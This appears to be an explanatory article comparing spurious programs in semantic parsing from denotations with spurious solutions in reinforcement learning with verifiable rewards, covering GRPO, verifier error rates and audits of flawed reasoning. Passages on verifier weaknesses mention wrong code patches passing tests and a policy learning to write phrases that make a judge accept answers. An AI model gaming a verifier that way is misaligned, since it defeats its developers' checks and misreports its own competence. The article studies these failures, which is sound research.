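# Spurious programs in learning from denotations, and what they teach about training with verifiable rewards

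## Learning from answers: semantic parsing and verifiable rewards

A semantic parser translates a question in ordinary language into a *program*, a formal expression that a computer can run to get the answer. From about 2010, researchers trained many parsers on only questions and answers, so the parsers had to find the programs themselves. They often found *spurious* programs, which return the right answer by accident and do not express what the question means. Developers of large language models now use a similar training signal in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to a problem, for example in mathematics or programming, and developers check the final result of each automatically. Training then makes the solutions that pass more likely. Because these checks can also pass a solution that is right by accident, some findings about spurious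 programs may also apply to RLVR.

### From annotated programs to answers

*Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) explains the task with the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?" A parser should turn it into the program max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)), which takes the primes, keeps those below 10, and returns the largest. Running the program gives 7. The parser only translates the question, and the computer finds the answer by running the program, so it is possible to understand the question fully without having worked out the answer.

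Hand-written rules drove the first such systems. LUNAR answered questions about moon rocks from a database, and SHRDLU carried out instructions in a toy world of blocks. Both coped with fairly complex language, but systems like these were hard to extend beyond their narrow domains, and from the 1990s researchers moved to learning from examples. An example was a question together with a program that an expert had written for it. One standard collection, Geoquery, has 880 questions about US geography. Its program for "What is the highest point in Florida?" is

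`answer(A,highest(A,(place(A),loc(A,B),const(B,stateid(florida)))))`

To write such a line, an annotator must know both Prolog, the programming language of the annotations, and the database's vocabulary. Liang, Jordan and Klein complained in *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics* (2011) that this requirement drastically shrinks the pool of annotators. The answer to the question is much easier to collect, since anyone with an atlas can look it up.

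*Driving Semantic Parsing from the World's Response* (Clarke, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2010) was among the first papers to train a semantic parser without annotated programs. The parser guesses a program for each question, a computer runs it on the database, and a feedback function returns +1 if the result matches the desired answer and −1 if it does not. In the more successful of the paper's two algorithms, a program that earns +1 goes into the training set as if an expert had written it. The parser then retrains on that set and repeats the process until the set stops changing. With its initial weights, the parser answered 22.2% of the 250 training questions correctly. After training, it answered 73.2% of 250 unseen questions correctly, about seven points below the 80.4% achieved by the same model trained on experts' programs.

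Clarke and colleagues calculated that figure by counting a program as accurate if it produced the right response, so a spurious program would have counted as a success in both training and testing.

A year later Liang and colleagues' parser reached 84.0% on the same Geoquery questions without any annotated programs, above the 80.4% that Clarke and colleagues' model had reached with them. For each part of a question, the parser keeps up to 100 of the most promising candidate programs, a shortcut known as beam search. In training, it runs the candidates for the whole question and adjusts its weights to raise the total probability of those that give the right answer. It repeats the search with the new weights, for five rounds. The result shows that answers were enough to train a competitive parser. It does not show that answers teach a parser better than programs do, because the two systems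 differ in many other ways, including the formal language of their programs. Liang later named the switch from programs to answers as one of two developments that had revived interest in the field.

Liang and colleagues also found that answers can be weak evidence that a program is right. Their other dataset had 640 questions about job postings, and on the database that came with it, close to half of the experts' programs returned nothing because no job fitted the request. Every program that asks for a nonexistent job returns the same empty answer, so that answer does little to identify the right program. They therefore replaced the database with a random one of 100 jobs, in which each job had each possible attribute (an employer, a programming language and so on) with probability 0.8. If one program lists the jobs at IBM and another lists the jobs using Java, they both include or both exclude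 any given job with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so they return identical lists with probability 0.68¹⁰⁰, or roughly 2 in 10¹⁷. The random database was unrealistic, since one job could have several employers, but it made a right answer strong evidence that the program was very probably right too, which datasets built on real facts can't guarantee.

As the field moved toward real facts, Berant, Chou and colleagues (2013), in *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs*, applied the method to Freebase, a public knowledge base with 41 million entities and 596 million assertions about them. Their parser answered 62% of questions correctly on an existing dataset, Free917, against 59% for the best earlier system, which had learned from annotated programs. They also built a new dataset, WebQuestions, by collecting questions from Google's search suggestions and paying crowd workers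 to answer them. Answers are cheaper to collect than programs, and WebQuestions is much larger as a result. It has 3,778 training examples with answers, while Free917 has 641 with programs, according to the Stanford NLP Group's *Sempre* page, which distributes both. The new questions were noisier and much harder, and the parser's accuracy on them was only 31.4%.

Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, then introduced a larger and harder dataset, WikiTableQuestions, with 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. Crowd workers wrote trivia questions about a table, following prompts that encouraged complicated questions, such as ones that required a calculation or contained the word "first". In a separate task, workers answered the questions, and Pasupat and Liang kept a question only if at least two workers agreed on its answer, which left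 about 69% of them. No test table appears in training, so a parser has to handle column names that were not in its training data. Their parser answered 37.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 24.3% for a simpler semantic parser.

### Right answers from wrong programs

Before training, Liang's toy parser has one rule that correctly translates "largest" as max and another that wrongly translates it as min. For the prime-number question, the answer 7 rules out the min program, which returns 2. But if the training question had been "What is the largest prime less than 3?", both programs would return 2, the only prime below 3, and the answer would give the learner no reason to prefer one over the other.

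Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, give a more lifelike case, built around this table of an athlete's results:

| Year | Event | Position | Time | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 400m | 2nd | 47.12 | Hungary |
| 2003 | 400m | 1st | 46.69 | Finland |
| 2005 | 400m | 11th | 46.62 | Germany |
| 2007 | relay | 1st | 182.05 | Thailand |
| 2008 | relay | 7th | 180.32 | China |

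The question is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" and the answer is Thailand. The table is the *world*, the data that a program runs on. A program's *denotation* is the result of running it on a world. A program is *consistent* if its denotation matches the annotated answer, whether or not it means the same thing as the question.

One *correct* program, which expresses the meaning, is `R[Venue].argmax(Position.1st, Index)`. It runs from the inside out. `Position.1st` selects the 2003 and 2007 rows, which have a 1st in the Position column. `argmax` with `Index`, the row number, keeps the row further down the table, which is 2007. `R[Venue]` returns that row's venue, Thailand.

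With `argmin` in place of `argmax`, the program keeps the higher row, for 2003, and returns Finland. This program is inconsistent, and training on answers can deal with it easily because the learner can detect that Finland doesn't match the labeled answer.

Another program also starts from the two 1st-place rows but keeps the one with the largest Time. The 2007 win, in a relay, took 182.05 seconds and the 2003 win, in a 400 metres, took 46.69, so this program also returns Thailand. It is consistent but *spurious*, because the question has nothing to do with race times. Pasupat and Liang give another spurious program, which takes the year in the last row, 2008, subtracts 1, and returns the venue for 2007. A learner given only the answer cannot distinguish either program from the correct one, and a question like this can have thousands of consistent programs.

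Changing the data shows that the time-based program is wrong. In one of the altered tables that Pasupat and Liang generated to filter out spurious programs, the 1st-place rows are Germany in 2003, with a time of 180.32, and China in 2005, with a time of 47.12. The correct program now returns China, from the last 1st-place row, but the program that looks for the largest time returns Germany.

Let x be the question, w the world, y the annotated answer, and z(w) the denotation of program z on w. Training on answers rewards a parser for finding any z with z(w) = y. This check does not involve x, even though only x distinguishes a correct program from a spurious one. The words of the question can still steer the parser, because it uses x to propose and rank programs.

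A parser may also be unable to produce the correct program. Pasupat and Liang report that their 2015 parser's candidates included the correct program in only 53.5% of examples. In the rest, any consistent program the parser found was most likely spurious, and the parser would still have trained on it. *Toward Code Generation* (Lee, Gottschlich and Roth, 2021), a survey of semantic parsing and its lessons for writing code, names spurious programs and the size of the search space as the two main difficulties of learning from denotations. Enlarging that space with a richer language of programs lets the parser reach more correct programs, but also many more spurious ones.

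### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Before RLVR, reinforcement learning for language models mostly relied on a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. RLVR replaces that model with a *verifier*, an automatic check of the result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the term to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular. Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

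Training starts from a prompt, such as a maths problem. The model being trained, called the *policy*, generates several complete responses, known as *rollouts*. A rollout usually contains a *chain of thought*, which is the reasoning the model writes before its final answer. The verifier then gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0. For maths, it typically extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. For code, it runs the program on a set of tests, and for a formal proof, it can use a proof checker. Some verifiers are language models that judge the response.

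A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy problem nearly every rollout earns it. The algorithm that DeepSeek-R1 made popular, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), therefore scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. The score, called the advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (Implementations add a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero.) Training then makes the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

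Suppose the prompt is Liang's question about the largest prime less than 10, and the policy generates eight rollouts. Three end in 7 and five end in a wrong answer, such as 9. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, so their mean m is 3/8 = 0.375 and their standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each accepted rollout gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each rejected one gets −0.375 / 0.484 ≈ −0.77.

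Suppose also that one of the three accepted rollouts reasons badly. It lists the odd numbers below 10 and returns the second largest, assuming that the largest is never prime. This gives 7, which happens to be correct. The rollout's advantage is +1.29, the same as for the two rollouts that checked for primes, so training reinforces all of its text, including the false assumption. As in the Thailand example, the method is wrong even though it gives the right answer here. For the largest prime less than 20, it gives 17 instead of 19.

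Dividing by s gives rare successes more weight. If only one rollout in eight passes, m is 0.125, s is about 0.331, and the lone success gets an advantage of +2.65, about twice what each success got before. That success has a large effect on the policy, whether it is rare because the problem is difficult or because the solution is a fluke. If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards don't change the policy.

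Whether the verifier was wrong to reward the odd-number rollout depends on what the designer wanted it to check. Gupta and Joshi define a *false positive* as a rewarded response that is incorrect by the designer's intended standard. Usually that standard is just a correct final answer, in which case the reward for 7 was right, but if the designer wanted valid reasoning, the same rollout is a false positive. They also point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

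### Where the two settings match

In 2010, Clarke and colleagues trained their parser with feedback of +1 or −1, which amounts to a verifiable reward. They kept the programs that passed and trained on them, much as a language model lab might do today. Most other parts of their setup also have counterparts in training language models with verifiable rewards.

| Semantic parsing | Verifiable-reward training |
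|---|---|
| Question | Prompt |
| Program | Chain of thought, or code |
| World (a table or database) | Test input; in a maths problem, the quantities it states |
| Denotation | Checked answer, or the output on a test |
| Comparison with the annotated answer | Verifier |
| Candidate programs found by search | Rollouts |
| Consistent program | Rollout that passes |
| Spurious program | Spurious solution |

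A *spurious solution* is any output, whether program, code or written reasoning, that passes the check without solving the task as intended. Learning from denotations most closely matches training with verifiable rewards when the output is code. Lee and colleagues treat code generation as semantic parsing into a general programming language, and a test suite is a list of worlds with an expected denotation for each.

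The link between the steps and the answer is loosest for written reasoning. Once a parser has chosen a program, executing it produces the answer, and in Liang and colleagues' model that step is deterministic. After a chain of thought, the model produces the answer as more text, so it can write muddled steps and then a correct number that it remembered or guessed, or sound steps and then a wrong answer. A spurious program is at least a true account of how the parser arrived at Thailand, whereas a bad chain of thought may have had little to do with how the model arrived at 7. That makes it harder to say what a reward for the answer reinforces. It also means that one cannot simply rerun the reasoning on new data, as one can with a program or a piece of code.

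The learners also start training from very different initial states. Liang and colleagues set every weight to zero, making all candidate programs for a question equally likely, and used short word lists (linking "most" to argmax, for example) to limit the number of implausible candidates. In Liang's toy parser, zero weights would make max and min equally likely for the word "largest". Weights of +1 on the good rule and −1 on the bad one would change the probabilities to 88% and 12%, but the parser has to learn those weights from answers. Early neural parsers started with only a little more information. The parser in Cheng and Lapata's *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker* (2018) began with pretrained vectors for English words and random values for all its other embeddings, including those for program symbols.

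A language model enters RLVR after training on an enormous amount of text, much of it showing people solving problems. Before it receives any reward, the model is probably already more likely to use max than min for "largest", so it should produce fewer absurd programs, such as those that subtract one from the year. It is less clear that pretraining protects against shortcuts that people also take, or against answers the model has partly memorized, and it may make these spurious solutions more likely. Pretraining could therefore help or hurt overall, and only experiments can settle which effect is larger.

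Tasks also differ in how easily their inputs can be varied. A question in WikiTableQuestions comes with a single table, but the table is separate from the question. If the rows change, "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" still makes sense, every candidate program still runs, and a person can find the new answer by looking at the table. Programming problems already have similar variation, because a test suite usually has several inputs and the code has to get all of them right. A maths problem typically has only one world, which is specified in its wording. Changing the 10 in "the largest prime less than 10" creates a new problem, which needs a new reference answer and a new chain of thought from the model. For a hard problem, finding the new answer may take as much work as finding the old one.

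## Estimating how many wrong solutions a check accepts

Before training starts, it helps to know how many wrong solutions would pass the check and how often the policy writes one. The two can differ a lot. A table question may have thousands of spurious programs that a good parser would never propose. A true/false question has only one lucky guess, but a policy may make it half the time. Semantic parsing researchers found a way to list nearly all of these wrong solutions, at least for short programs. For language models, the practical approach is to estimate how often the policy writes them.

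### Listing every program that gives the right answer

A beam search over table programs builds large programs out of small ones. It sorts partial programs into *cells* by category (what the program returns, such as a set or a relation) and size (how many building steps it took). Each cell keeps only the programs with the best scores, so the search can discard a piece of the correct program early because that piece scores poorly by itself.

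Pasupat and Liang replaced this with *dynamic programming on denotations*, which relies on many partial programs returning the same thing. It adds the denotation to the cell's label. In the athlete's table, `argmax(Position.1st, Index)` returns the 2007 row, and so does `argmin(Event.Relay, Index)`, which picks the first of the two relay rows. Both programs return a set and take four steps, so they share the cell (Set, 4, {2007 row}). Looking up the venue of either one gives Thailand, in the cell (Set, 5, {Thailand}). The search therefore needs only one program from a cell to find out which other cells it can lead to.

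This shortcut is safe only if each rule's result depends on nothing but the denotations of its parts. Looking up a venue meets that condition, but a rule that returned the longer of two programs would not, because programs with the same denotation can have different lengths.

The search goes through the cells twice:

1. The first pass fills the cells from the smallest size up to a limit of seven, keeping one program per cell. It then finds the cells that contain the annotated answer and traces back every combination of cells and rules that leads to them, including combinations whose programs it had thrown away as duplicates.
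2. The second pass builds the programs again and keeps all of them this time, but it uses only the combinations that lead to the answer.

Across 14,152 training questions, the first pass created about 153,000 cells per question, and the second needed about 2,000. Those cells yielded about 25,000 consistent programs per question on average. To check whether these included the correct ones, Pasupat and Liang tried to write correct programs by hand for 300 questions and succeeded for 84%. The enumeration contained the handwritten program for 76% of the 300. Beam search found it for 53.7%, even with trained weights to guide it.

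Most of the 25,000 programs are spurious. On the questions with a handwritten program, an average of about 3,000 programs were equivalent to the correct one. This suggests that roughly one consistent program in eight is right, although the two averages come from different sets of questions. A learner that picked a consistent program at random would usually train on a wrong one.

Real learners choose correct expressions more often than random selection would, but sometimes not often enough to learn well. In *Logical Parsing from Natural Language Based on a Neural Translation Model*, Li, Li and colleagues (2017) applied the same kind of search to spoken-style sums such as "five plus three times two". From the expressions with the right value, they kept those that most resembled a stored example, then trained on the one to which their neural network gave the highest probability. Only about 45%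 of the expressions chosen this way were correct. The network then got 72.7% of test sums right, compared with 100% when it trained on annotated expressions.

### What share of rewards goes to spurious solutions

The same reasoning applies to a language model, with probabilities in place of counts. Let c be the probability that a rollout's reasoning is valid, and b the probability that flawed reasoning still ends in an accepted answer. Assume that valid reasoning always passes. Then a fraction c of all rollouts pass with valid reasoning and a fraction (1 − c)b pass with flawed reasoning, so among the rewarded rollouts

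spurious share = (1 − c)b / (c + (1 − c)b)

Suppose the policy writes 1,000 rollouts and c is 0.2, so 200 are valid and pass. If b is 0.02, then 16 of the 800 flawed ones pass too, and the spurious share is 16/216, or about 7%. If the question is true/false and flawed reasoning gives the right answer half the time, 400 of the 800 pass, and the share is 400/600, or about 67%.

| Chance that flawed reasoning passes | c = 0.5 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.01 |
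|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.02 (an open-ended answer, say) | 2% | 7% | 28% | 66% |
| b = 0.1 (ten plausible integers) | 9% | 29% | 66% | 91% |
| b = 0.25 (four options) | 20% | 50% | 83% | 96% |
| b = 0.5 (true/false) | 33% | 67% | 90% | 98% |

Difficulty matters as much as the answer format. An open-ended problem that the policy solves properly once in a hundred tries has about the same spurious share as a true/false question that it solves properly one time in five. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the reasoning in a small model's correct-answer rollouts from 0 to 5. As this predicts, the grades were lower on problems that the model had rarely solved before training. One problem asks for the volume of a three-dimensional region. The model describes the region as a flat square with an area of 256, multiplies by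 1/8 for no valid reason, and gets the correct answer, 32.

A developer can observe the pass rate p but not c. Since p = c + (1 − c)b, they can use an estimate of b to calculate c = (p − b)/(1 − b). On true/false questions, where random guessing gives b = 0.5, a 60% pass rate implies a c of only 0.2. If p is below b, the formula gives a negative c, which means that the assumed b was too high. For example, the policy may be choosing a plausible wrong option more often than random guessing would.

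The obvious advice is to avoid multiple-choice questions or discount them heavily. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical language model trained with reinforcement learning only on multiple-choice questions, concludes that the model could learn to pick correct answers without mastering the clinical logic. *Big-Math* (2025), which presents a dataset for reinforcement learning, uses text patterns and a language model to detect multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no questions. Its builders refined these filters over five to eight rounds of manual checks, until they caught more than 98% of the targeted questions.

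Integer answers are much harder to guess. An answer in AIME, an American mathematics competition, is an integer from 0 to 999, so a uniform guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Wrong solutions can match the correct answer more often than that, because flawed reasoning doesn't produce answers uniformly and competition problems often reduce a fraction or other richer answer to one integer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that asks for m + n, where m/n is a probability. The correct probability is 7/22, but a solution that wrongly arrives at 9/20 gets the same total, 29.

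Even open-ended answers can be easier to guess than they look. Mang and colleagues made a 4-billion-parameter model answer competition problems without written reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, 64 different random guesses would include it 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some answers during pretraining, but note that their evidence is only correlational. It is also much easier for the correct answer to be among 64 candidates than to be the model's first choice, so these figures don't translate directly into values of b, though they do show that the number of possible answers is a poor guide to b.

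### Error rates of current verifiers

Most published error rates for verifiers concern wrong final results only, so they leave out cases like the flat-square solution above.

Gupta and Joshi's survey collects these rates. Answer matchers rarely accept a wrong answer. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they recognise only 86% to 93% of right answers on average, and 35% to 58% on general science questions. They usually reject right answers for trivial reasons, such as a different notation or stray punctuation. They do accept wrong answers in a few odd cases. For example, one matcher accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more.

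*TinyV* (2025) reports that a popular answer matcher wrongly rejected 87,000 responses that two language models both judged correct. These were 38.5% of the 226,000 responses it rejected. This widely cited percentage is not the share of correct responses that the matcher rejects, because the calculation leaves out the correct responses it accepted.

Test suites for code have the opposite weakness of accepting wrong solutions. When researchers gave the programming benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests, models' success rates fell by up to 19% to 29%. The original tests of MBPP, another benchmark, accept 15.3% of the samples that fuller tests reject, though inspection found only about half of those accepted samples to be wrong. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repairs, an attacker that made repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests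 but was known to be wrong. Because the attacker searched for such patches deliberately, an ordinary policy would find them less often. Tests written by language models tend instead to reject correct solutions. In one set, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference repair.

Models that judge answers also tend to accept too much, but Gupta and Joshi include a clear exception, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM.

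| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher, on the MATH-500 benchmark | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, tested with artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The last column shows how much of the training signal survives if the errors are random. Write ρ⁺ for the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong output and ρ⁻ for the chance that it rejects a right one. Right outputs earn an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and wrong ones an average of ρ⁺. The difference is

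J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only this difference can push the policy toward right outputs. The language model in the table therefore provides about half the signal of a perfect verifier, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the scale again. At J = 0, right and wrong outputs get the same average reward, so the policy has nothing to learn from, and if J is negative, training favours wrong outputs.

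A policy can improve even when J is small. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi review, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions reduced J to 0.2. Their Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they flipped only 30%, at a J of 0.4, so the formula leaves something out. It also treats both kinds of error as equally harmful. In code experiments by Rad and colleagues with J fixed at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of right programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. More importantly, the formula assumes that an error depends only on whether the output is right. It does not cover errors that the policy can learn to trigger, for instance by writing a phrase that makes the judge more likely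 to accept an answer.

A verifier with a low error rate can still give many of its rewards to wrong answers if the policy is seldom right. When 20% of a policy's answers are right, 62% of the answers that the language model in the table accepts are wrong. When 80% are right, only 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. Judging the quality of a verifier's rewards therefore requires knowing how good the policy is on those problems, as well as the verifier's error rates.

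The formula for J also works under the stricter standard, which counts only valid reasoning as correct. Then ρ⁺ is b, and if valid reasoning always passes, J = 1 − b. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that, with large enough groups, GRPO raises the probability of valid reasoning on average whenever J is positive, meaning that valid reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer. In the true/false example with c = 0.2, valid rollouts get an advantage of +0.82 and flawed ones an average of −0.20, even though two thirds of the rewarded rollouts are flawed.

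So a high spurious share doesn't necessarily ruin a training run. But the proof treats all flawed reasoning as one group. The −0.20 is an average over the half of flawed solutions that fail, at −1.22, and the half that pass, at +0.82. A bad method that always passes on a given problem, like the odd-number shortcut for primes below 10, still gains as much as a valid one.

### How often correct maths answers rest on flawed steps

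*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reported an early audit with fairly reassuring results. From a reading of a 62-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 questions from the MATH benchmark, it estimated that 8% of the correct answers rested on incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The rate was 30% at the hardest level and about 30% for problems where majority voting failed but a single one of 256 attempts had the right answer.

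Later audits used harder problems and found unsound reasoning behind a much larger share of correct answers. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with three rounds of review by different experts. The models answered 117 of 146 competition problems correctly, but the reasoning was sound in only 49.6% of those answers. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning.

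These counts also give a rough value for b. Of the 146 solutions, 58 were sound, and all 58 had the right answer. Of the 88 flawed solutions, 59 also had the right answer, so b was about 0.67. That is high for problems where a guess is almost never right, probably because many of the flawed solutions were mostly right. The graduate students required every step to follow logically, so a solution that found the correct pattern without proving it counted as flawed, though its answer would usually be correct.

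Mang and colleagues found a somewhat lower rate in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained with rewards for the final answer alone. Four PhD students judged its solutions and found flaws in 152 of the 403 (38%) that had correct answers. Across this model and a second one that they had trained differently, the pooled rate was 14% on MATH problems and 53% on the harder OlympiadBench.

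Their examples help show which of these flaws resemble spurious programs. One problem describes a process that reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model treats each of the three steps as a full round, so it undoes only two rounds instead of six. Its answer is still correct, because every two rounds return the point to where it was, so undoing two gives the same result as undoing six. With five rounds, the same mistake would give the wrong answer. The solution is like the program that finds Thailand by looking for the largest race time, since both reach the right answer by a method that only happens to work in that case.

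Other flaws are less serious. The most common type, a missing check of a precondition, accounted for 34 of the 131 cases. An example is dividing by x without ruling out that x is zero. Numerical coincidences and "miracle steps", where the correct result appears after steps that don't lead to it, together accounted for 43. So perhaps a third of the flawed solutions were spurious in the sense of the table example, and the rest had a mix of gaps, untested assumptions and harmless slips.

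Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, told human annotators to ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. They still found flawed solutions in every model and benchmark they tested, with higher rates on harder benchmarks. On AIME problems, a mathematics model with only 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a general model with 70 billion, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

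It is uncertain how far this carries over to current models. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems on which all of their small model's correct answers had come from flawed reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. Humans found flawed reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and in 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27. Those problems were chosen because they were prone to flawed reasoning, so the same models' typical rates should be lower. The best models of late 2026 are also much stronger. But developers train strong models on harder problems, and the spurious share depends on how hard the problems are for the model.

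### Sampling or enumeration

Reading a sample of accepted rollouts is the useful audit that takes the least effort. It works for any kind of output, and it weights each flaw by how often the policy produces it. If 10 of 100 sampled rollouts are wrong, the estimated error rate of 10% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether a dataset needs work.

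A language model can check solutions at scale, as long as people also check a sample to measure its biases. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two open models were poor at spotting flawed solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in Mang and colleagues' tests, missing 9 of 304 flawed solutions, but it also flagged 93 of 555 valid ones. For the model trained on final answers, Gemini would have put the share of flawed solutions at 46%, whereas the humans found 38%.

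Sampling often misses rare flaws. If one accepted rollout in 100 uses a particular shortcut, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it, and GRPO may later make that shortcut common. The audit also goes out of date as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without access to reference answers that caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

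Enumeration can find rare solutions because it lists programs whether or not any parser would propose them, but it misses anything outside its language. Pasupat and Liang's search could not find programs that had more than seven steps or needed addition, and they restricted several rules to keep the number of denotations manageable. A list of 25,000 programs also doesn't show which ones a learner is likely to choose. The method also needs partial solutions that a computer can run and group by result, which small programming languages provide. Half a paragraph of mathematical reasoning has no denotation, so it can't be grouped this way.

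For written reasoning, the closest substitute is to enumerate answers instead of solutions, as Mang and colleagues did with their lists of 64 answers. The correct answer was on the list for 83% of the problems where the model's solution contained a miracle step, compared with 63% for other kinds of flawed solution. A developer could run this test on every problem before training and set aside those that the policy can answer without a derivation. The test would not catch the reflected-point case, because the model derived that answer using a flawed method that happened to work.

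## Why training on answers can reinforce a spurious solution

A policy that writes a few spurious solutions at the start of training could write fewer or many more by the end, depending on how each update treats different solutions that earn the same reward. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) explains this for semantic parsers, and most of its argument also applies to GRPO.

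### The SCONE task

Guu and colleagues used SCONE, a dataset of instructions that change a small world. Its three domains involve beakers of chemicals, a row of shapes, and a stage with ten positions, where people wear coloured shirts and sometimes coloured hats. Each example has five consecutive instructions and includes the state of the world after each one, but no programs.

In one case, a man in a yellow hat has to move to the left of a woman in blue. The correct program is

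`move(hasHat(yellow), leftOf(hasShirt(blue)))`

The program `move(hasShirt(red), 1)` has the same effect, because the man happens to wear a red shirt and the spot to the woman's left happens to be position 1. A parser that trains on this spurious program learns to translate "man in the yellow hat" as `hasShirt(red)`.

A program can pick out a person by shirt, hat or position, and it can give a destination as a number or relative to another person. These options multiply over several instructions. Guu and colleagues found at least 1,600 consistent programs per example on average, almost all of them spurious. Their parser was a neural network that started with random weights and wrote programs one token at a time.

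### What one update does

Let R(z) be 1 if program z is consistent and 0 if it is not. The parser's pass rate on a question x is then

P = Σ R(z) p(z | x)

where the sum runs over all programs. Reinforcement learning (RL) maximises the expected reward, which is the sum of P over the training examples. Maximum marginal likelihood (MML), the usual objective for semantic parsers at the time, maximises the sum of log P. Guu and colleagues show that for each example, both gradients have the form

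Σ q(z) R(z) ∇ log p(z | x)

The last factor is the change in the network's weights that makes z more probable. R(z) removes the inconsistent programs, and q(z) sets how strongly the update favors each remaining program.

| Objective | Weight q(z) of a consistent program | Total weight of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward (RL) | p(z \| x) | P |
| MML | p(z \| x) / P | 1 |

Under RL, an example with a pass rate of 0.5 has 500 times the influence of one with a pass rate of 0.001, whereas MML gives them equal influence. This matters a lot for a parser that starts from random parameters, since nearly all its pass rates are close to zero. When Guu and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed only the weighting, the parser trained with RL weighting completed at most 0.6% of the five-instruction test examples in any domain, compared with 33.5% to 48.3% with MML weighting.

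Within a single example, however, the two objectives split the gradient among the consistent programs in the same way. The gradient of log P is the gradient of P divided by P, so MML takes a longer step in the same direction. GRPO with large groups also takes a longer step in that direction, because it divides the gradient by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(P(1 − P)). At a pass rate of 0.01, GRPO multiplies the RL step by about 10 and MML multiplies it by 100. All three give the most weight to the consistent program that is already the most probable.

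### How a spurious program gets ahead

Summing the gradient over every program is infeasible, so training uses only the programs that a search finds. RL usually samples them from the policy, and MML usually finds them by beam search. Both methods mainly find programs that already have high probability under the policy. If the correct program is improbable, the search misses it, the update doesn't raise its probability, and the next search misses it again. Any spurious program that the search did find becomes easier to find. Since there are thousands of spurious programs and only a few correct ones, the search usually finds a spurious one first.

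Misra, Chang and colleagues describe the same feedback loop in a parser for questions about tables (*Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations*, 2018). After training, the parser's top program was spurious for 53 of the 100 training questions they examined. One question asked which teams had more than 21 losses, but the parser's program selected clubs whose number of losses equalled the value in row 15.

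Even when all tokens start with equal probability, shorter programs start out more likely, because each extra token lowers a program's probability. With ten choices per token, a program two tokens shorter starts out 100 times as likely. Guu and colleagues observed an initial advantage of this size for short programs, which are often spurious.

Better search alone would not solve the problem. Suppose the search finds every program, but a spurious one is 100 times as likely as the correct one. The weights in the table are proportional to probability, so the spurious program gets about 99% of the weight and the correct one about 1%, although both earn a reward of 1. Guu and colleagues conclude that the correct program would need many updates to catch up, and might never do so.

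If the parser trained on that example alone, the correct program would fall further behind the spurious one. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple model in which training adjusts one score for each option and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If two options tie for the highest reward and some other option earns less, the ratio of the more likely tied option's probability to the less likely one's keeps growing.

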